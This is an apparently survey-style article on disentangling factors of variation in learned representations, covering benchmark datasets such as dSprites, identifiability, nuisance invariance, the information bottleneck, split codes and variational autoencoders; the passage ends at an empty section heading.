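# Disentangling factors of variation in learned representations, and why latent factors resist human interpretation

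## Factors of variation, nuisance factors and learned codes

Disentangling factors of variation is a goal of representation learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system should re-describe raw data before using them. Most data have several causes. A photograph of a face depends on whose face it is, the expression, the lighting and the camera position, and every pixel mixes all of these. A *factor of variation* is one such source of difference between data points. The data usually contain no record of these factors, such as a label giving the angle of the light in each photograph. Researchers would like a learning system to turn each image into a short list of numbers, with one number following the lighting, another the viewpoint, and so on. They disagree about whether a system can learn to do this from unlabelled data, how to tell whether it has, whether people would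 understand the result and whether it would be useful.

Much of the field takes its stated aim from *Representation Learning*. In that paper, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) conjectured that the choice of representation matters so much because some representations entangle and hide the underlying factors more than others.

### Drawing an image and reading it back

Most of the problem already appears in a case much simpler than faces. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a collection of black-and-white images, 64 pixels on a side, each showing a square, an ellipse or a heart. Each shape comes in 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The release lists colour as a sixth factor, but the colour is always white. The other five factors determine all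 4,096 pixels of an image.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) lays out the usual two-step account of how such data arise. First, some process draws values for the factors, written together as z, such as a heart, the third size, upside down, column 10, row 4. Then a *generator* g turns those values into a picture, x = g(z). For the shape images, g is a drawing program, and z fully determines the picture. Other collections have randomness in the second step too. Locatello and colleagues made a version of the shape images with random noise behind the shape, so the same five values give a different picture each time. For ordinary photographs, g is the physics of light, surfaces and lenses, which nobody can write down in full.

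The learning algorithm receives only x, so it has to invert g to recover z, and this is not always possible. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no method could recover its full rotation from a picture. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019) faced the same problem in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, when they photographed objects on a robot arm. They needed an arm whose joints never lined up with an object's axis of symmetry, because turning such a joint could leave the picture unchanged.

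An *encoder* turns an image into a *code*, or *representation*, which is a list of numbers. Each number is one dimension of the code. A *decoder* turns a code back into an image. *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) describes the autoencoder, a common way to train the two together without labels. The model encodes an image and decodes the result, and training adjusts both parts to shrink the squared difference between the output and the original. With no further constraint, the model could just copy its input, which would be useless, so designers give the code few dimensions or add a penalty.

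Probabilistic models related to this design treat the numbers in the code as *latent variables*, unobserved quantities that the model infers from the data. Bengio calls latent variables "anonymous" when they have no preset human meaning. A model with a ten-dimensional code, the size Locatello and colleagues used, may reconstruct the shape images well even if its builders don't know which dimension varies with rotation, or whether any does.

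### Two codes for the same position

If the shape is in column 10 and row 4, a code can store its position as the pair (10, 4) or as the sum and difference, (14, 6). Half of 14 + 6 gives the column and half of 14 − 6 gives the row, so a decoder could draw a perfect image from either code.

If the shape moves one column to the right, the column-and-row code changes from (10, 4) to (11, 4). The sum-and-difference code changes from (14, 6) to (15, 7), so a single change in the scene changes both numbers. Changing only one number in the sum-and-difference code also changes both the column and the row. Raising the sum from 14 to 16 while keeping the difference at 6 moves the decoded shape from column 10, row 4 to column 11, row 5.

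The column-and-row code is *disentangled*, meaning that each dimension, or each known block of dimensions, depends on only one factor. The sum-and-difference code is *entangled* because each dimension mixes several factors, although the code loses no information. Raw pixels are far more entangled, since whether the middle pixel is white depends on all five factors.

Locatello and colleagues note that disentanglement has no generally accepted formal definition, and they work with the intuition that changing one factor should change one number in the code. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) gives a precise version. A learned decoder ĝ is disentangled if g(z) = ĝ(h(z)) for some map h from the true factors to the code that splits into separate functions, each taking one factor and producing one part of the code. For position, h must have the form (h₁(column), h₂(row)), which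 cannot produce the sum and difference of column and row. The definition ignores order and units, so a code that lists the row first or measures the column in millimetres also passes. Matthes and colleagues use the term partial disentanglement when one part of the code combines several factors, such as column and row, while the other parts depend only on their own factors.

The part of the code that represents rotation should probably use more than one number, because a shape that keeps turning returns to its starting position and a steadily growing number does not. Two numbers that trace a circle, such as the sine and cosine of the angle, would return to their starting point too. Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015) encountered this problem in *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, with shape images much like these. Their model's pixel error after four turns was 21.5 when it represented each turn by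 adding the same vector to the code, compared with 2.87 when the step could depend on the current code.

### Nuisance factors, and whether to discard them

A *nuisance factor* changes the data but carries no information about a given task. For a program that names the shape in an image, rotation, size and position are nuisances, since a heart is still a heart when it is turned, resized or moved. But a robot that has to grasp the shape needs to know its rotation. Whether rotation is a nuisance therefore depends on the task, even when the images are the same.

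*Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (Desjardins, Courville and Bengio, 2012) uses faces as an example. Identity is irrelevant to a system that reads expressions but essential to one that recognises people. The example also shows that nuisance factors are hard to ignore because they can account for most of the variation in the data. When compared pixel by pixel, pictures of two people with the same expression can be far apart, while two pictures of one person with different expressions are close together.

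One way to handle nuisance factors is to discard them. A code is *invariant* to a factor if it carries no information about that factor. A code that records only "heart" is invariant to the other four factors, which makes it ideal for naming shapes but useless to the robot. A disentangled code would serve both purposes because it keeps all five values in known places, so the naming program can read one part and the robot can read the others.

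Bengio, Courville and Vincent distinguish the two goals in the same way, by whether the information survives. They argue for disentangling because designers often cannot say beforehand which factors a task will need, and a single set of learned features may end up serving several tasks with different needs. They conclude that the safest policy is to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little as practical. This argument is persuasive for a general-purpose system, but much less so when there is a single, known task. For that case, a formal theory describes what an ideal code should keep and drop.

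Bengio and colleagues accept that a code may have to shrink. They guess that the variations least represented in the training data should be dropped first, much as principal component analysis, a classical compression method, drops the directions in which the data vary least. In the face example, if expression changes the pixels less than identity does, a rule like this could discard expression and keep identity, even when the task depends on expression.

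In a perfectly disentangled code, each part is invariant to every factor but its own, and the whole code still varies with every factor. Trained models achieve this only partly. Reed and colleagues trained a model on images of cars, with 512 numbers reserved for the identity of the car and 128 for its pose. They supervised the training by indicating which of the two blocks each pair of images should share. They then measured how well each block could be used to judge whether two new images showed the same car, or the same pose, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The identity block scored 98.5 on cars and 50.1 on poses, so by this test it held almost no information about pose. The pose block scored 95.6 on poses but also 85.2 on cars, so it still held a good deal of information about identity.

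### Independence, information and identifiability

Two variables are *statistically independent* if knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. The five factors of the shape images are independent because every combination occurs once, so a heart picked at random is as likely to be in column 3 as in column 30. Factors in photographs are rarely independent; boats, for instance, mostly appear on water.

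*Mutual information* measures how far two variables are from being independent, as the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The column has 32 equally likely values, so finding it takes five well-chosen yes-or-no questions, or five bits. If the collection were half hearts and half squares, with every heart in the left 16 columns and every square in the right 16, knowing the shape would save one of the five questions, so shape and column would share one bit. In the real collection they share none. In the sum-and-difference code, the sum alone carries only about 0.7 bits about the column, and so does the difference, but together they carry all five.

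Factors are *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) describes which changes are usually allowed. A method may recover the factors in a different order, and may stretch or bend the scale of each one separately, but it may not mix them.

Suppose the column and row that specify position were continuous and independent, and each followed a bell curve of the same width. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, would also be independent and follow bell curves of that width. An algorithm that assumes two independent bell-curve factors therefore has no basis for choosing columns and rows over diagonals, since both predict the same images with the same frequencies. Statisticians have known this for decades as the problem of factor rotation, as *Identifiability of latent-variable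 and structural-equation models* (2023) recounts. The problem disappears if the generator only adds up weighted factors and those independent factors have some other distribution. It returns when the generator may be any curved function, and Locatello and colleagues proved a version of this for independent factors in general. Matthes and colleagues point out that, in practice, two training runs of the same model may settle on incompatible factors, such as columns and rows in one run and diagonals in the other.

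### Image collections with known factors

Checking a code against the true factors requires knowing those factors, and ordinary photographs don't come labelled with them. In the protocol of Locatello and colleagues, the model trains only on images, but the evaluation assumes full access to the process that generates them. The tester can then fix one factor, such as rotation, vary the others, and look for a dimension of the code that stays constant. This is easy with artificial images, which Gondal and colleagues describe as cheap to produce, with factors that are easy to control.

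Besides dSprites, three datasets recur throughout the literature. Shapes3D, which Burgess and Kim released in *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018), shows a coloured object in a coloured room. Cars3D derives from images that Reed and colleagues rendered from 199 car models; the benchmark version in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) has 183. For the older SmallNORB, described in *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0* (2005), Huang and LeCun photographed 50 physical toys with two cameras for research on object recognition. Gondal and colleagues nevertheless group it with the datasets that are not real-world.

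| Collection | Factors, with the number of values of each | Size |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | kind 3, size 6, rotation 40, column 32, row 32 | 737,280 images |
| Shapes3D | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, size 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 images |
| Cars3D | car model 183, camera elevation 4, viewing angle 24 | 17,568 images |
| SmallNORB | category 5, toy within category 10, camera elevation 9, viewing angle 18, lighting 6 | 48,600 image pairs |

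Datasets with known factors, such as dSprites and Shapes3D, are still the standard tests in 2026. They let researchers compare a learned code with the true factors, which aren't known for ordinary photographs. *From Core to Detail* (2026), for instance, presents a model that ranks the coordinates of its code by entropy, roughly how much variation each one carries. On dSprites, which has five factors, entropy dropped sharply after the fifth coordinate in all four training runs. On Shapes3D, which has six, the drop came after the seventh or eighth.

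These collections are unrealistic in ways that Locatello and colleagues concede. They have only a few factors, all discrete, independent and evenly spread, with no hidden common cause that makes two factors vary together. To see how much this matters, Gondal and colleagues built a closed platform in which a robot arm held up printed objects. They photographed every combination of seven factors, over a million images in all, and made two simulated copies of the collection, one realistic and one crude. They trained 270 models and found that codes learned in simulation worked poorly on the photographs. The choice of method carried over better. The model and settings that scored best in simulation beat a randomly chosen model on the real images 72% of the time when the simulation was realistic and 78% when it was crude. Even these photographs, though, were taken in a box with black walls and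 uniform lighting, and the seven factors were independent by design.

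## Keeping what the task needs and discarding the rest

A program that names objects in photographs doesn't need information about the camera's viewpoint. If its code records viewpoint, the program can learn coincidences in the training photographs. In a small collection, for example, most of the mugs might have their handles on the right, and a classifier that uses this clue will do badly on mugs turned the other way. A code without viewpoint information prevents that mistake, even for viewpoints that never appeared in training, and takes less memory. Researchers who favour discarding nuisance factors such as viewpoint add that nobody has to list or label these factors, because a code that keeps only what predicts the label drops all of them at once.

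### Sufficient, minimal and invariant codes

Achille and Soatto (2017) turned this view into a set of definitions in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. They write x for the data, y for the task variable (here the object's name), n for a nuisance and z for the code. In this section, z therefore no longer stands for the true factors. I(a;b) is the mutual information between a and b, and a nuisance has I(y;n) = 0.

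A code z is *sufficient* if it carries as much information about the task y as the data x do, so that I(z;y) = I(x;y). A sufficient code is *minimal* if no other sufficient code carries less information about the data, I(z;x). A code is *invariant* to a nuisance n if it carries no information about it, so that I(z;n) = 0. Minimality is measured in bits, so a minimal code may still be a very long list of numbers.

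Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement, since an image is a sufficient code for itself. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) looks for minimal sufficient codes in brain circuits. It calls a network that merely passes its input through a "copycat" and relies on minimality to rule it out.

Achille and Soatto call n a nuisance if it shares no information with the label y. They reject as too weak a definition that only requires n to add nothing about y once the image is known, because when the image settles the label, even the object's shape would count as a nuisance. But if boats mostly appear on water, the water shares information with the label "boat" and therefore isn't a nuisance under their definition, although a boat on a trailer is still a boat. In *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019) accept that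 training without nuisance labels can't remove a feature such as race or gender if it predicts the target but is unwanted for another reason, so someone has to label that feature first.

With these definitions, Achille and Soatto prove that any data can be written as x = f(y, n), a fixed function of the task variable and a single nuisance independent of it. The proof only needs y to take discrete values, such as object names. We can put all possible mug images in some order, and do the same for every other class. A random number n between 0 and 1 then gives how far along the order to go. Drawing a label, then n, and looking up the image reproduces the data with the right frequencies. Since n has the same distribution for every label, it is independent of y. Everything in an image apart from its label therefore fits into one nuisance. But the order is arbitrary, so this nuisance need not mean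 anything to a person. For example, n = 0.3 might pick out a mug seen from the left and a car seen from behind.

### How much room a code has for nuisances

The central result concerns a sufficient code that depends on the nuisance only through the image:

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

The information that the code carries about any nuisance is at most its total information about the image, minus what the task needs. The argument is short:

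1. The encoder sees only the image, so the code can't carry more information about the label and the nuisance together than it carries about the image: I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x).
2. The left side splits into what the code reveals about the nuisance, I(z;n), and what it then reveals about the label to someone who knows the nuisance, I(z;y|n).
3. Because label and nuisance are independent, knowing the nuisance can't make the code less informative about the label. So I(z;y|n) is at least I(z;y), which for a sufficient code equals I(x;y). Subtracting this from both sides gives the bound.

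Suppose a collection of images shows 8 classes of object from 16 viewpoints. All 128 combinations are equally likely, each image determines both class and viewpoint, and nothing else varies. The class takes 3 bits and the viewpoint 4, so an image carries 7 bits. A 5-bit code that is sufficient for the class must use 3 bits for the class, so it can hold at most 2 bits about viewpoint, perhaps which quarter of the circle the camera was in. A sufficient code of 3 bits holds nothing about viewpoint. With real photographs, the 2 spare bits might describe the lighting or the background instead, but the code could still hold at most 2 bits about each nuisance.

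Achille and Soatto also show that there is always some nuisance for which the information a sufficient code holds about it falls short of the limit by no more than the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the image. When the image fully determines the label, this gap is zero, and a sufficient code is invariant to every nuisance exactly when it is minimal. A designer can therefore obtain invariance by reducing the total number of bits in a sufficient code, without identifying the nuisances.

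Depth helps in the same way. If each layer of a network takes its input only from the layer before, information about a nuisance can shrink from one layer to the next but never grow. Narrow or noisy layers shrink it further. All this assumes that the last layer is still sufficient, which Achille and Soatto concede is harder to achieve as networks grow.

One experiment illustrated the effect with photographs of celebrities. A network learned to recognise 40 yes-or-no attributes, and a generator then learned to redraw each face from the network's code alone. With a light penalty on the information in the code, the redrawn picture stayed close to the original, including the background. With a heavier penalty, the generator kept hair colour, sex and expression but changed the background and hairstyle.

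### The information bottleneck

The usual training objective for this purpose is the *information bottleneck*, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. Training looks for the code that minimises

H(y|z) + β I(z;x)

H(y|z) is the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that remain once the code is known. The second term adds β for every bit that the code keeps about the image. In the example with 128 images, the two terms sum to 7β for a code that copies the image, 3β for a code that holds only the class, and 3 for an empty code, which leaves all three bits of the label unknown. The class-only code has the lowest sum when β is between 0 and 1, and the empty code has the lowest when β is above 1. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) proves that, in general, no code has a lower sum than an empty one when β is 1 or more.

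The same paper also proves that if a first-stage code is sufficient, a second stage that compresses that code can do as well as a compressor that works from the original data, whatever weight the objective puts on compression. The objective therefore doesn't require a network to discard nuisances while it learns. The network can learn a sufficient code first and compress it later.

Ordinary training may not reach the minimal code. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) attributes this to too many adjustable parameters and too little regularisation, but maintains that some compression always occurs. Jaiswal and colleagues describe the bottleneck as very hard to optimise, because the encoder must be powerful enough to separate the factors for training to remove only nuisance information.

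A separate question is when compression happens during training. Achille and Soatto suggest that their theory could explain small experiments in which networks fit the labels quickly and compressed only later. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, found one kind of compression that comes first. They fed chaotic signals into a fixed random network of 500 units and trained a layer of ten numbers on top of it to help predict the signal's next step. They repeated this with 100 versions of the network that differed in settings such as how fast its activity fades. The learned codes soon became similar across versions, with half of that change complete by about the eighth pass through the data. A second kind of compression, in which the code predicts its own future better than the separate units do, fell at first, then rose, and was halfway through that rise only at about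 pass 40. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the prediction targets, the early phase still appeared but the later rise did not, so only the later rise depended on learning the task. Because the early invariance was to the network's own settings, the experiment doesn't show when a network discards nuisances in the data, such as viewpoint.

### Splitting the code

Several groups preferred to keep all the information and sort it. Cheung, Livezey and colleagues (2014) objected in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* that supervised training discards style and pose, which other tasks may need. They trained an autoencoder with a two-part code. One part predicted the label, and the other held whatever else the decoder needed to reconstruct the image. For a handwritten 5, the first part would give the digit, and the second its slant and width.

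The difficulty is keeping the label out of the remainder, and Cheung and colleagues used a *cross-covariance penalty* for this:

C = ½ Σᵢⱼ [ (1/N) Σₙ (ŷᵢⁿ − ȳᵢ)(zⱼⁿ − z̄ⱼ) ]²

Here ŷᵢ is the i-th label output, zⱼ is the j-th number in the remainder, and the bars mark averages over a batch of N images. The inner sum measures whether the two rise and fall together across the batch. The penalty squares this for every pair and sums the results. Batches of 50 images were enough. On faces with seven labelled expressions, the trained model could change the expression while leaving the other features largely intact. Without the penalty, changing the label part had no effect on the picture, because the remainder already held the expression, spread over hundreds of dimensions.

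However, covariance detects only linear relations. If a number in the remainder is +1 or −1 with equal probability for smiling faces and 0 for all others, its covariance with the smile label is zero, even though any nonzero value identifies a smiling face.

In *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016) trained a model using only information about which images shared a label. Training alternated between two tasks. In the first, the model reconstructed an image from its own remainder and the label part of another image of the same class. In the second, it combined the remainder of one image with the label part of an image from a different class. The second task usually has no correct image to compare the output with. For example, there may be no photograph of one person in another person's exact pose. They therefore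 also trained a *discriminator*, a network that learns to distinguish real images of a class from generated ones, and trained the model to generate images that the discriminator would classify as real.

They then trained new two-layer probes to predict the label from each part. On game characters, toys and faces, the probes that used the remainder were wrong 59.8%, 79.9% and 96.4% of the time, compared with 60.7%, 80.0% and 96.4% for guessing. The probes that used the label part were wrong 5.2%, 13.5% and 0.08% of the time. The error was highest for toys, probably because the model was trained on only 25 of them.

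Jaiswal and colleagues joined the two traditions in 2019. Their code has a predictive part p and a nuisance part m, and training maximises

α I(p;y) + I(x;{p,m}) − λ I(p;x) − γ I(p;m)

The first two terms reward predicting the label and rebuilding the image from both parts. The third penalises the information that the predictive part keeps about the image, as in the information bottleneck, and the fourth penalises overlap between the parts. Overlap is hard to measure directly, so one version of the method uses the identity I(p;m) = I(p;x) + I(m;x) − I(x;{p,m}). In the 128-image example, if the predictive part holds the 3 bits of class and the nuisance part holds the 4 bits of viewpoint, the overlap is 3 + 4 − 7 = 0 bits. If the nuisance part instead copies the whole image, the overlap is 3 + 7 − 7 = 3 bits.

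The split code was compared with a pure bottleneck that uses a special form of noise, which allows I(z;x) to be computed exactly. The split code in the table uses a different overlap penalty, which scored slightly higher.

| Task | Bottleneck alone | Split code |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, angles seen in training | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| Rotated digits, turned 65° (unseen) | 70.7% | 73.2% |
| Identity of faces | 83% | 87% |
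| Chairs, unseen angles | 84% | 88% |

Probes trained afterwards predicted rotation, lighting, pose and orientation no better than chance from either kind of code, so the bottleneck alone had already removed all the nuisance information these probes could detect. Splitting the code helped the predictive part keep more of what the task needed.

Other researchers who followed Mathieu and colleagues changed the training. *Disentangling Factors of Variation by Mixing Them* (2017) trained a decoder on random mixtures of features from two images, again with an adversary. *CLEAR* (2025) needs labels only for content. It reuses Mathieu and colleagues' swapping test and adds tests on combinations of content and style that never occurred in training. Other work proves that data augmentation can isolate content from style under stated assumptions.

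### The shortcut and the shifted zero

*Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) identifies two ways a split code can fail even when it reconstructs every image. The model received pairs of images of the same car from different viewpoints, and had to put the viewpoint in one part of the code and the car in the other.

In the first failure, which Szabó and colleagues call the *shortcut problem*, the encoder puts a complete description of the image into the viewpoint part and the decoder ignores the car part. Mathieu and colleagues had warned of this degenerate solution, and Szabó and colleagues produced it with rendered cars. Their plain autoencoder transferred viewpoints well when the viewpoint part had 2 dimensions, but got worse as they enlarged it to 16 and then 128. When they added a discriminator, the size no longer mattered. The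 discriminator received pairs of images. Some were real pairs showing the same car. In the others, the model had generated the second image from the car part of the first image and the viewpoint part of an unrelated one. To pass as real, the generated image had to show the same car as the first, and the decoder could get that information only from the car part. This forces the decoder to use the car part, but it doesn't force the encoder to keep information about the car out of the viewpoint part.

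An adversary cannot fix the second failure, the *reference ambiguity*. In the example with 8 classes and 16 viewpoints, the encoder could number the viewpoints from a different starting point for each class, so that viewpoint 0 means the front of a car but the left side of a mug. The decoder knows the class, so it can undo the shift and redraw every image perfectly. All 16 numbers are equally common in every class, so the viewpoint part contains no information about the class, nor the class part about the viewpoint. But if the decoder combines a mug's viewpoint number with a car's class, it draws the car from the wrong side. If all eight classes start from different points, the viewpoint number alone narrows the 16 possible viewpoints to 8, which provides only one of the four bits needed to identify the viewpoint.

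Szabó and colleagues prove that such a solution exists whenever at least two values of the varying factor are equally likely, even for a learner that sees every possible image. This is because pairs of images of the same car contain no information about how the viewpoints of different cars correspond. In their experiments, the problem didn't appear with handwritten digits, game characters or cars on a white background. It did appear when they put random photographs behind the cars, though most viewpoints still transferred correctly. Something in the networks or their training made a shared zero more likely, at least on simple images, but the theorem doesn't predict when this will happen.

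### Nuisances that a probe misses

Most claims of invariance rest on a probe or an adversary that failed to detect the nuisance factor. A successful probe proves that the information is there, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is gone, because it may be in a form that this probe can't detect.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) tested this on text. During training, an adversary tried to recover a protected attribute of the writer from the code, while the encoder learned to prevent this. A new attacker, trained afterward on the same codes, recovered the attribute substantially more often than the original adversary, whose final success rate of about 50% had looked like perfect removal. Training had removed some of the information but had only hidden the rest from the original adversary.

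A better adversary doesn't guarantee that the unwanted attribute is removed, because the training signal can be misleading. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that when the task label and the unwanted attribute agree on the examples nearest the classifier's boundary, the adversary can be exactly as accurate on a code that keeps the attribute as on one that has discarded it.

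Designers of split codes often check instead whether the remainder as a whole follows a standard bell-curve distribution. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, prove that passing this check guarantees nothing about what the remainder reveals about the label. For example, a bell curve can be split into ten equally probable regions, one for each digit. The remainder then still follows a perfect bell curve overall, but it reveals the digit completely.

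Bach and colleagues found that a trained model with separate content and style codes had leaked the digit into its style code. The style code passed the check for a normal distribution, but a linear probe identified the digit from it every time, and the decoder used that information too. When they combined the content code of one digit with the style code of another, an independent classifier recognised the digit that had supplied the style in 96.5% of cases. When they requested a particular digit and drew the style at random, they got the right digit only 16% of the time, although the content code classified digits with 99.15% accuracy. Four other models also leaked, at 74% to 93%, including two with a penalty on total correlation. These four are weaker evidence because each had a single code with no separate place for the digit.

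The strongest of four remedies was *gradient reversal*, which trains the encoder against an adversary. It lowered the probe's accuracy to 21%, compared with 10% for guessing. None of the four reduced the dependence between content and style within a single class, and the two must be independent there as well for a model to combine them freely.

Style and content can also leak into each other in recent systems for other kinds of data. *VQ-Style* (2026), which transfers style between recorded human movements, penalises mutual information between the content code and the style labels because style can otherwise end up in the content code. In image generation, Zhou and Chen (2026) report in *CLeaR* that suppressing a reference picture's content more strongly may weaken its style, while keeping more of the style may let the content back in.

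An upper bound on the information a code carries about a nuisance would be better evidence than a failed probe. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) derives one that we can estimate during training. Within a class, the code's information about a nuisance is at most its information about the image, which is at most the average divergence between the code's distribution for each image and a shared distribution for the class. If this divergence is small, the code can carry little information about any nuisance, including those nobody has probed for. A large divergence is ambiguous because it also includes useful differences between members of the class. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) extends Achille and Soatto's bound to a two-part code, but the extended bound limits only the parts' combined information, so it can't show that one part is free of nuisance information.

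### When the task is not known in advance

Bengio and colleagues warned against guessing which factors a later task will need, and the 128-image example shows why. The 3-bit code contains no information about viewpoint, and no later processing can recover it. If someone then wants a robot to grasp the objects, they have to restart training from the original images.

In *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, Achille and Soatto (2017) consider machines that act on a stream of video but have too little memory to keep all of it. They want such a machine's internal state to hold all the information that control requires and nothing more. They point out that deciding whether to steer a vehicle to the right doesn't require a model of how surfaces reflect light. The task can also be broad, such as predicting future measurements, on which many decisions depend, or answering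 several questions at once. If the task is to give both the class and the viewpoint, a sufficient code needs all 7 bits, and viewpoint is no longer a nuisance.

This answer works well for a vehicle controller, whose designers know what it has to do. For a general-purpose system, someone still has to guess what the task includes, and if it includes everything, the code must keep the whole image. Postponing the choice looks safer for such a system. By the two-stage theorem, compressing a sufficient code later does not worsen the bottleneck objective. In the experiments of Jaiswal and colleagues, models that stored the nuisances in a separate part of the code also identified faces and chairs slightly more accurately than the pure bottleneck did. The remaining reasons to discard information early are to save memory and computing time.

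## Separating every factor by making the code's parts independent

Cheung, Mathieu, Jaiswal and their colleagues used labels, or at least knowledge of which images shared a label, to decide what belonged in each part of their split codes. Most image collections lack this information, and a designer who wants to keep every factor may not know what the factors are. Other researchers therefore tried to find the factors from the statistics of the images alone. If the factors vary independently, a code that gives each one its own dimension has statistically independent dimensions. So these researchers trained models to produce independent dimensions, hoping each would follow one factor.

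This relies on the converse of the argument, which isn't true in general. For example, when column and row follow bell curves of the same width, their sum and difference are independent too, so a code can have independent parts without separating column from row. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *β-VAE*, but defend the approach because independent dimensions very often matched the factors in their experiments.

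### Factorial codes

Researchers call a code *factorial* if its dimensions are independent, because the probability of a whole code is then the product of the probabilities of its parts. *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (Ridgeway, 2016) gives the example of four shapes in four colours. Each shape and each colour has probability 1/4, and each combination has probability 1/16. A factorial code stores nothing twice, and mixing its parts can produce combinations that don't appear in the data.

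The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had argued for factorial codes on both biological and computational grounds. In 1989 he and two colleagues proposed searching for the lossless binary code that minimizes the sum of its digits' individual entropies. If that sum exceeds the information in the data, the excess is redundancy between digits. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the search into a contest between an encoder and a set of predictors. Each predictor learns to predict one dimension of the code from the others, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. According to Higgins and colleagues, these early unsupervised methods did not scale well.

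### The variational autoencoder

The model that made the idea practical for images was the *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. An ordinary autoencoder gives each image one exact code, whereas a VAE gives it a range of codes. Training repeats four steps:

1. The encoder reads an image x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the code. These define a bell curve over the values that the dimension might take for this image. Together the curves form the distribution q(z|x).
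2. The model draws a code by computing z = μ + σε in each dimension, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the noise comes from outside the network, training can calculate how a small change to μ or σ would alter the result.
3. The decoder turns the code into a prediction for every pixel. The better the prediction fits the original image, the higher the log-probability log p(x|z).
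4. A penalty measures how far q(z|x) is from a fixed distribution p(z), called the *prior*. In the prior, every dimension is an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

E is the average over the draws in step 2. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Each dimension contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. A dimension with those values for every image carries no information about the image.

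To carry information, a dimension needs different means for different images and little noise around each mean. Suppose the dimension has mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole collection, and σ is the same for every image. The penalty then averages log₂(1/σ) bits. It is zero for σ = 1, one bit for σ = 1/2 and five bits, enough to specify a shape's column, for σ = 1/32.

### β as the price of information

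Higgins and colleagues changed the VAE by multiplying its penalty by a number β, usually larger than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

They derived this from the problem of reconstructing the images as well as possible while keeping the divergence below a limit. Training reduces the noise in a dimension only while each extra bit raises the log-probability of the image by more than β bits.

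In the information bottleneck, a weight of 1 or more on the code's information made an empty code optimal, since one bit in the code could remove at most one bit of uncertainty about the label. A β-VAE can still keep information at a weight of 4 because its decoder predicts each pixel separately. Knowing the column of a heart improves the predictions for many pixels at once, and the total improvement is far more than the five bits needed to specify the column. As β rises, details that affect few pixels are lost first. Higgins and colleagues report that a high β can blur reconstructions and lose factors that barely change the pixels. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, measured this loss on photographs of celebrities. When they raised β from 1 to 8, a simple classifier's accuracy at detecting wavy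 hair from the code fell from 70.2% to 63.7%, while its accuracy at detecting a fringe stayed at about 90%.

Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a higher β separates the factors because a model with little capacity has to find the most efficient description of the data, and the independent dimensions of the prior push this description towards independent factors. Later work offered a geometric explanation. If β is too high, the code has less capacity than the factors need and the model mixes them again, so an intermediate β works best.

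### Splitting the penalty into three terms

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, asked which part of the penalty was responsible. The answer starts from q(z), the distribution of codes over the whole collection, which is the average of q(z|x) over all images. Write q(zⱼ) for the distribution of dimension j alone, and ∏ for a product over dimensions. For any image and any code,

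q(z|x)/p(z) = [q(z|x)/q(z)] × [q(z)/∏q(zⱼ)] × [∏q(zⱼ)/p(z)]

because the intermediate terms cancel. The prior is itself a product, p(z) = ∏p(zⱼ), so the last bracket splits into one ratio per dimension. Taking logarithms and averaging over images and draws gives

average penalty = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

I(x;z) is the mutual information between image and code. KL(q(z) ‖ ∏q(zⱼ)) is the *total correlation*, which is zero exactly when the dimensions are independent. The final sum measures how far each dimension, taken alone, departs from the prior's bell curve.

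Total correlation distinguishes the two position codes from the shape images. The column and row carry 5 bits each and 10 bits together, so their total correlation is 5 + 5 − 10 = 0. The sum and difference carry about 5.7 bits each but still only 10 together, so their total correlation is about 1.4 bits. A penalty on total correlation therefore favours the column and row. This works only because the positions are evenly spread and the code mixes them in a simple way. A flexible network could first transform the column and row so that each follows a bell curve, then mix them without increasing the total correlation. This possibility is central to Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

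### What each method penalises

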